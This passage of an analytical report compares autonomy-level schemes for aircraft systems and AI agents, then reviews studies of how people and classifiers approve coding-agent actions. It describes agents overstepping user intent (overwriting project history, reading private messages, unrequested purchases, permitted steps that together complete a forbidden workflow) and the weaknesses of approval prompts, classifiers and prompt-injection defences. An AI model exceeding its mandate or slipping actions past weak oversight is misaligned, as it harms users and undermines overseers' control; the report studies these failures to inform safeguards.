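The boundary between 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, and 2B, which it calls collaboration, is probably the weakest part of the scheme. An inspector can check whether the division of tasks is fixed or flexible. It is much harder to check for "shared situation awareness", which EASA also expects at 2B, even though it concedes that AI systems only represent the situation and have no such awareness. The authority column doesn't separate the levels either, because at both the user must be able to intervene in every action.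 For example, a virtual co-pilot might offer to take over the radio but wait for the pilot to agree. Its division of tasks is flexible, as at 2B, but its need for approval suggests 2A. The rule about doubt would make it 2B, which requires more evidence, so a company might remove the flexibility just to avoid producing that evidence.

Both levels also depend on a pilot who notices mistakes. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) acknowledged that people may trust these systems too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, a question J3016 does not cover.

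### From concept paper to rule

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal rule proposal that grew out of the concept paper. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, and that the public had three months to comment. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes a classification by level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion, so the proposal keeps both measures.

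AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described the first as a proposal and did not list the second among its recent work.

The concept paper now goes further than the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI, and took comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the proposal's opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. A person can monitor it remotely and step in when alerted, or an independent "operational oversight system" can replace that person.

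The same post describes a new credit for AI that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The system could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. The second issue had ruled out any reduction for machine-learning components. The credit could bring useful systems into service sooner, but it would loosen the severity-based requirements that make the AI levels reasonably safe to use.

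Nobody yet has much experience of EASA's levels in service. EASA's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that the framework would allow the first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also by Dubois, named warnings of runway overruns and detection of other aircraft as likely early uses. In September 2026 EASA still wrote that the industry was "exploring" AI to assist aircrew. The aviation levels are carefully designed, but few products have tested them, so they are weaker evidence than the metro grades.

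### Which of these conditions agents meet

Metro operators fence off the line, and EASA makes applicants declare the conditions in which their systems will work. An agent that browses the web works without such limits, and any page it reads may contain something its developer did not anticipate, including instructions that someone planted to mislead it. A company can restrict the agent's surroundings, as a metro operator does, by running it in a sandbox with only the files and tools that one job needs.

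The railway grades also depend on a short, stable list of tasks. A shop's refund agent could have such a list: check the order, decide whether to refund it, pay the money and write to the customer. A regulator could then draw up a table like the one for trains, showing who does each task at each grade. Nobody could do that for a general-purpose agent, which people buy because they don't know in advance what they will ask of it.

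AI agents almost never need approval before use. In aviation, a company needs a certificate before it can fly a safety-related system, so gaps in the guidance for Level 3 tend to keep Level 3 systems from flying. In most software markets, a company can release its product despite a gap in the rules. EASA's second issue also covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. An agent's developer may change the model, the tools and the default settings several times a year, and each change could undermine the evidence for the agent's level.

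Pilots and control-room staff have to qualify for their jobs, and applicants to EASA must state what training they assume users will have. Companies that train staff to oversee their agents could meet similar requirements, but makers of consumer agents mostly could not.

The separate measure of severity would be the easiest to copy. A regulator could rate an agent by the worst thing its permissions allow, such as spending its full budget or deleting live data, and set requirements based on both that rating and the autonomy level. This would be fairly simple for a refund agent with a daily limit of £500. It would be harder for an agent that can use everything on its owner's laptop, but the regulator could follow EASA's rule and assume the higher severity when in doubt.

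EASA's rule that the highest level counts would work less well. Claude Code in Manual mode would probably be Level 2A, because the developer decides and the agent then acts. In auto mode overnight, it would be closer to Level 3, with the classifier serving roughly as EASA's independent oversight system. Since one product does both, its static level would be 3. Most general-purpose agents would also be Level 3, so the level wouldn't help a regulator choose between them. The rule would be more useful for agents that a company has locked into one mode, because the company would have to remove the more autonomous modes, not just switch them off, to qualify for a lower level.

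## Level schemes proposed for AI agents

EASA wrote its levels for aircraft, so their poor fit with general-purpose agents is unsurprising. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed scales specifically for AI agents. These scales look similar, with five or six levels from human control to machine control, but they measure different things, so the same agent can rank at the top of one scale and the bottom of another.

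The schemes are easier to compare using a hypothetical company that runs one coding agent, built on one model, in three ways. On a developer's laptop, the agent asks before each command. In a sealed test environment, with a copy of the code and no network connection, it runs freely. For urgent jobs, it also runs freely but has live credentials, the passwords and keys that let it change the company's real systems, including the customer database. This last arrangement is plainly the most dangerous, and the sealed environment is probably the safest.

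### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role that the design leaves to the user.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request and suggests actions | Plans the work and approves any action the agent suggests |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans with the user and does its own share | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
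| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step | Approves or rejects, and can say beforehand which actions need approval |
| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

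In the paper's running example, a user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, tools and request are the same at every level. An L3 agent asks what format the user is looking for, an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, and an L5 agent writes the report without asking.

A coding agent that asks before each command is hard to place, but L2 may be the best fit because the developer can edit the files or take over at any time. Feng and colleagues write that even a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which suggests L1. But at L1 the user does the long-term planning, and this agent makes its own plan. Someone who knew only the names of the levels would probably choose L4, "approver", because the developer mostly approves things. However, an L4 agent asks only when it is stuck or the step is consequential.

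An agent that runs freely is L4 if it still stops for blockers and L5 if it doesn't. Its level is the same whether it works in a sealed environment or has live credentials. Feng and colleagues intended this, since they treat an agent's tools as separate from its autonomy. They also concede that two levels can carry similar risks. For example, some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign, but an agent that needs one click of approval to do so is about as risky as one that needs none.

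### How a certificate would work

Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificates would add some of the context that a level alone leaves out. A developer would choose a level and give an outside assessor a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The assessor would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the assessor would issue a digital certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. "L5 in a sealed test environment" is much more informative than "L5", just as a driving automation level is more informative when stated with its operational design domain.

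The assessor could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. Feng and colleagues compare the arrangement to Cloudflare, which issues encryption certificates to websites that meet basic requirements. That comparison seems optimistic, because a program can check a website's configuration in seconds, while an assessor has to find out when an agent will ask for help.

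They propose an assisted evaluation, in which the amount of help an agent needs to pass determines its level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is rated L5 if it reaches a pass mark. If it doesn't, the assessor repeats the tasks with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. An L1 agent would need five rounds, so an assessor can save money by starting at the level they expect the agent to have.

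This partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A clumsy agent that never asks for anything and deletes half the files would fail alone and might pass only with a lot of help, so it could get a lower level than a skilful agent with identical controls. A better test would check directly whether the agent stops when nobody answers. Even then, ordinary tasks might not include the one command that should trigger a request. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions, along with how to prevent users from approving everything without reading it.

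A certificate lapses when the agent's specifications or environment change, for example when the agent gets a new tool that can manipulate a database. The developer then has to apply again, though the assessor can deal with minor updates faster. Users can connect such a tool to many agents themselves, so a certificate could lapse without the developer knowing.

It is less clear what should happen when a user changes a setting. Switching Claude Code from Manual to auto mode doesn't change the agent's tools or environment, but it does change the user's role, which the certificate covers. Since the certificate states a maximum, an assessor could certify the most autonomous mode available, as under EASA's rule, but most general-purpose agents would then be L4 or L5. Certifying each mode separately would be more useful, but anyone relying on the certificate would then need to know which mode was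 on.

Calls between agents are a bigger problem. Suppose the coding agent, certified at L5, calls a database agent certified at L4, which must ask its user before deleting a table. The coding agent made the request, so it is the user by Feng and colleagues' definition. It can approve the deletion within a second, and both agents will have behaved as certified with no human involved. A certificate would therefore need to specify which approvals must come from a person.

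### Levels for deciding who pays

Interface designed its five levels to help courts decide who is liable for harm. The levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and what the agent can access. Agents at levels 1 and 2 do a few narrow tasks under close oversight. Agents at levels 4 and 5 pursue broad, open-ended goals, and a level 5 agent has very open access and little human oversight.

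The brief is least clear about level 3. In its summary, responsibility begins to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, but in its main text, liability stays with users up to level 3. A company with a level 3 product would mainly want to know who is liable.

Interface also uses the levels to consider strict (no-fault) liability. It thinks level 5 agents may be dangerous enough to justify it, and that level 4 agents may be too, depending on built-in checks such as limits on where they can act. It doubts that strict liability is justified for levels 1 to 3, because those agents have a more limited range of action. This reasoning fails for an agent that has wide access but asks for approval before acting. If the company's coding agent had live credentials and asked before each command, a user could still wipe the database by carelessly approving one.

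The brief divides everyone involved into developers and users. It would often hold the developers jointly responsible, so that a victim doesn't have to work out whether the model or the software around it was at fault. This is sensible for the victim, but some companies, like the shop with the refund agent, are both developers and users.

Interface prefers to base rules on autonomy because rules based on a model's capabilities miss how much control the user keeps, and rules based on particular uses fit badly with an agent that people use for many purposes. Both points are fair. Interface also accepts that putting the levels into practice is a "key challenge", because a test would have to account for the agent's tools, its restrictions and how people interact with it.

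### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for use inside ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. They grade an agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do.

| | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a single bounded task when a human calls it | Recognises patterns or returns a result |
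| 2 | Gives advice, and humans carry it out | Reasons well enough to help with decisions |
| 3 | Carries out a workflow under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a human defines |
| 4 | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | Runs operations within policies that humans have authorised | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts |

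The capability grade sets the highest level an agent is allowed, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. The company then uses its existing risk questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and lowers the allowed level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They grade it C4 but run it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data further along. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is graded C3 but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and wrongly sized equipment can't be changed once it is down a well. These reasons are more useful to an outsider than the levels, because a regulator who saw only "A3" couldn't tell whether the company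 had decided well.

The first system is also relevant to agents that call each other. Each of its component agents is C3, but Zheng and colleagues grade the whole system C4 because the agents can together diagnose and repair a fault. Certifying each agent separately would not have shown that the system is C4.

An A2 agent only gives advice, so it does less than an A1 agent, which carries out small tasks, despite its higher level. A3 is broad, covering actions that a human approves, actions that somebody can reverse, and actions with some other safeguard. Committing code to a repository counts as reversible, unlike sending control commands to a chemical plant.

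Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions, but they have not yet tested whether reviewers do, and list this as future work. They also say that other organisations may want more or fewer levels.

### Four scores in place of one

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which is the agent's power to affect its surroundings. It adapts its six autonomy levels from the driving levels. The "principal" in the table is whoever the agent works for.

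| Score | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that takes a longer series of actions | A family of related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the principal for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
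| 4 | Does everything in certain circumstances | Balances many subgoals, some of them hard | Most areas of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Generates its own goals without limit | All of them |

The efficacy score combines how much the agent can change and where it acts. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people.

| Agent's impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
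|---|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

They give an autonomy score of 3 to both the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool access. Claude also scores 3 for efficacy, but AlphaGo scores only 1 because it can't affect anything beyond a board game. A Waymo taxi scores 4 on both measures. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would have no reason to treat a Go program differently from an agent that can operate a web browser.

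Each score is supposed to inform a different decision. Autonomy helps determine how closely someone should monitor the agent, and efficacy helps determine what safety requirements it needs. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is doing what people want. Generality indicates whether one industry's regulator can deal with the agent or whether the rules have to be broader.

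The efficacy table doesn't suit software agents very well. An agent that deletes a live database acts on the real world without a human in between, but it doesn't handle physical objects, so it falls between "mediated" and "physical". The table also gives an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation the same score as one with intermediate power in a mediated environment, although the simulation can usually be reset. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the table initial guidance, and suggest adjusting the weightings or adding speed, scale and reversibility. They add that nobody has yet settled how to measure the four properties, and that a profile can change with an agent's tools or deployment. They recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment.

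### The coding agent on each scale

Some schemes define levels by access and safeguards. *CAGE-1* (2026) is a method for companies to judge whether an agent is ready for use. At Level 0 the agent stays in a sandbox. At Level 1 it can look things up but not act, and at Level 2 it needs approval before it acts. A Level 3 agent is monitored and can take limited actions within a defined authority. Level 4 adds safeguards, including continuous monitoring, safe behaviour when something fails and periodic reviews.

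Applied to the company's coding agent, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Scheme | Asks before each command | Runs freely in a sealed environment | Runs freely with live credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L2, with a case for L1 or L4 | L4 or L5 | L4 or L5 |
| Interface | 3 or 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | A3 | A3 or A4 | A4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | C4 | C4 | C4 |
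| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| *CAGE-1* | 2 | 0 | 3 or 4 with the required safeguards, otherwise none |

Several of these placements are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction, so a strict reader might give the agent the same score throughout, because asking for permission doesn't change what the agent could do without permission. Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the sealed agent is A3 if someone is supervising it and A4 if not.

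Suppose the worst the agent can do in the sealed environment is waste £50 of computing time, but with live credentials it could delete the orders of 100,000 customers. If each order costs £20 to fix, the damage is £2 million. Feng and colleagues' scale gives the agent the same level in both cases, and so does Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy score. Zheng and colleagues' scale may do so too, although under their procedure the company would probably refuse A4 for an agent with live credentials. Interface and *CAGE-1* distinguish the two cases because both include what the agent can reach as a criterion.

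*CAGE-1* comes closest to ranking the three arrangements by danger, but its levels don't rise steadily with risk either. A Level 4 agent has more safeguards than a Level 3 agent and may well be safer. A law that imposed duties "from level 3 upwards" would cover different agents under each scheme.

The two scales also differ on Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent. It ranks near the top of their scale, but Zheng and colleagues would probably grade it C1, which limits it to A1, the lowest level on the Zheng scale. The first rating would show that the agent was running unattended, and the second that it shouldn't be. A regulator might want to know both, but would need two separate numbers.

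### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as they hand over control, and that developers should stop short of the top level. The authors work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their scale depends on how much of a program's course the model determines:

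- In a simple processor, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next.
- In a router, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
- With a tool call, it chooses a function and what to feed into it.
- A multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, industry surveys and marketing for agents, and identified 14 values at stake, such as accuracy and sustainability. They then reasoned about how more autonomy would affect each one. They concluded that the risk grows for nine of the values, including privacy, safety and security, and expected both benefits and risks for the other five, such as efficiency. The risks include errors that build up over many steps and actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. They found "no clear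 benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, humans should still keep some control over it. They are responding to people who want full autonomy. Some researchers think fully autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence or compensate for human errors, and others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous.

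Their general claim is plausible, because removing a human removes one chance to catch a mistake if everything else stays the same. But everything else rarely does, and many of their examples are about permissions rather than autonomy. They warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, but even a router could do that if one of its paths made payments. In their privacy example, an agent that can reach someone's phone conversations and social media publishes intimate details. Limiting its access would prevent that at any level of autonomy.

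Their security analysis supports a boundary between the top two levels. Below that boundary, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block the agent from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent can write code that nobody foresaw. This is a good reason for extra care at the top level but does little to justify the three lower boundaries. Even at the top level, cutting off the agent's network access can restore much of the protection, as in the company's sealed environment.

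Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The computers had only presented information, a role that most scales would put near the bottom. The incident is strong evidence for human checks before an irreversible action, but it doesn't show that risk rises with the level of autonomy.

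A ban would also need a better definition of full autonomy. The coding agent writes and runs new code in all three arrangements, so it counts as fully autonomous under the wording of their scale, even when a developer approves each command. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would probably exclude the sealed agent and the one that asks first. A legislature that copied the first wording would ban many ordinary coding tools, while copying the second would lead companies to argue about what counts as a constraint.

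Other researchers make exceptions for contained agents. Feng and colleagues think careful development of L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, and that users may sometimes make the results worse, for instance when the material is too complex for them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent is wholly contained, reliably aligned with human aims and significantly limited in what it can do. The sealed coding agent is a reason not to make a ban absolute, because it can do a night's work without putting much at risk. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is much stronger for agents whose reach nobody can limit in advance.

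They still recommend adopting levels widely so that developers and users understand what a system can do. Their scale is quite good as vocabulary, because a programmer can often assign a level by reading the code. It would be a poor basis for safety duties, because the level depends on who decides the program's next step, and adding an approval prompt or removing a password doesn't change that.

### Attempts to measure autonomy

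There is still little evidence about how the levels work on real agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied Mirsky's L0 to L5 scale to a group of live agents. On that scale, an L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks by itself, and an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a human. The agents in the study fell below L3, which requires more than getting stuck and waiting for help. Mirsky's levels have little in common with those of Feng and colleagues. Knowing when to call a human raises an agent's level on Mirsky's scale, whereas an agent that consults its user more often has a lower level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

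*Data Agents* (2026) adapts the driving levels for agents that work with data. It combines autonomy with quality in another way, since its L4 agents are reliable enough to need no supervision. An unreliable agent left unsupervised doesn't clearly fit any of its levels, though a regulator would be especially interested in such an agent.

Staufer and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' levels to 30 products and also recorded details that the levels leave out. These included which actions need approval, whether one approval covers later actions, whether the user can revoke that approval, and how users can watch and stop the agent. For the company's coding agent, these details would be more useful than knowing that it is "L4 or L5".

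In November, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reported a survey of how much autonomy software developers say they give their coding agents in 11 activities. The scale ran from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of developers gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. The figure was 39% even for security and compliance, where mistakes can be expensive.

The ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Even so, developers' overall tendencies and the average differences between activities together left 70.3% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be measurement error, and two developers could easily mean different things by a 4. But if the pattern is real, a regulator can't infer a coding agent's autonomy from the kind of work it does, and would have to find out how each developer uses it.

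## Human approval in practice: coding agents

The company that runs an agent can observe what developers let it do, while a survey relies on what they report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all the work there is programming. The API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents, has more varied traffic, but Anthropic sees only individual tool calls, such as a database query, and can't reliably link them into sessions.

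Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it and checked the results against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the study's figures for it are upper limits.

### What experienced users do

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn it off.

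More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes, in effect, that users move from human-gated agents to supervised ones.

That is plausible, but there is little evidence for the second half. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. The interruptions are therefore good evidence that people notice when the work goes badly, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a command about to delete the wrong table.

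The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had run about five a day. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise in auto-approval to growing trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that less careful review could explain it. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time.

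The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. This resembles the "approver" level that Feng and colleagues describe, except that the agent decides when to consult the human. An inspector can't tell from the settings when it will do so, and the next model may stop at different points. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

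The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks it partly reflects how much work people were willing to hand over.

In the API data, a human was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

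### Why one product has no single level

*Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, describes six modes. The last column of this table applies the terms "human-gated" and "supervised" to them.

| Mode | What runs without asking | How it would be classed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, and a few other actions | Human-gated for most other actions |
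| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands | Human-gated for the rest |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the classifier approves where auto mode is available | Human-gated before it edits |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the classifier | Supervised if somebody is watching |
| Don't ask | Reading project files and tools approved in advance; it refuses nearly everything else | Supervised if somebody is watching, but with narrow permissions |
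| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Supervised if somebody is watching |

Even these labels are approximate. In bypass mode, Claude Code still asks before some deletions of critical folders, unless the user has turned that prompt off too. In auto mode, it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, so a session's label can change without anyone choosing to change it. If the agent is running where no one can approve its actions, it stops instead.

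Users can also weaken Manual mode without leaving it, by writing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule in June 2026. Many of those rules covered any Python script, which in practice means almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A regulator who classed Claude Code as human-gated that summer because Manual mode was its default would have been wrong about much of its use.

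Asking the developers would not necessarily help. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the November survey of coding-agent users, originally asked about autonomy in terms of Feng and colleagues' five roles. Pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale. The pilot had only three participants, but all were the kind of people who would have to apply such levels.

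In its February study, Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product all determine how autonomous an agent is in practice. It advised policymakers to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require a human to approve every action, which it said would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has an interest in this advice because it sells agents that are more valuable when they run for longer. Whether the advice is right depends mostly on how many dangerous actions people catch when an agent asks for their approval.

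### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans, it published a study comparing human approval with its classifier. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests as usual. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

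The testers refused 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of them stopped, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one in ten commands (110) got past both the testers and the classifier. Together the two would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone, so they did not cover for each other as well as a regulator might hope. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it missed. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, though the 5% represents only six refusals, too few to be sure.

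The 13.6% catch rate may be too low for real work. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and a developer whose agent is connected to a live database might read prompts more carefully. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Still, the same pattern appears in drivers, who stop checking a car that nearly always drives correctly.

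Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. A model graded them for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm, at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the problem of testers having nothing to lose, but the users had chosen their own modes, and those who chose Manual mode may have been doing riskier work, for which the documentation recommends it.

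Anthropic was testing its own product throughout, although an outside vendor ran the sessions with the testers. The company had also been more cautious in an earlier account by its engineers, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what its user wanted. The classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

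In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The engineers wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action, and was no substitute for such review on high-stakes systems. The August announcement still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

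Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted the main comparison the day after it came out. He wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly would not keep them safe, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier explains little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models in bypass mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package disguised as a normal part of running a project's tests. He thinks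 it is safer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says that it used the findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data are specific to Claude Code. The August figures therefore can't show whether people who use the other apps for email or documents review requests better or worse than programmers review shell commands.

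### What independent studies found

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. One group reviewed every action, a second reviewed only those that a model escalated, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

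People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. The difference is unsurprising because supervision was their whole task, it lasted only 18 actions, and the prompts described each action in plain language. In the second group, the model escalated all seven excessive actions, and people then approved 46% of them. An automated check that refers suspicious actions to a human therefore stops only those the human rejects, whereas Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks the action and leaves Claude to find another way.

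The third group did worst and blocked about 40%. They could have ruled out whole categories of action, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Still, approval is a poor way to keep an agent within its original task if people readily extend the task when the agent asks.

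Many professional developers approve some agent actions without checking them carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 professional developers, of whom 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't protect against a command that deletes a folder or copies a password, because neither action shows up in the code.

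The same survey suggests that developers do not check their agents' actions more closely when more is at stake. Those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than the rest for six of seven types of action. These are the developers' own estimates, and the volunteers who took part are not representative of the profession, but people seldom overstate their own carelessness.

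Human approval can fail because users turn it off or because the prompt doesn't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

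Better approval prompts help to a limited extent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted and the file name looks harmless, so someone who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse.

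Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt. They approved 32.5% when the prompt included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when it arranged the same facts to show the combined consequence, though the difference between those two results could be chance. The better prompts also took longer, with a median decision time of 33 seconds for the most informative one and 16 seconds for the conventional one. At 100 prompts a day, reviewing would take 55 minutes instead of 27, and few developers would keep that up for long.

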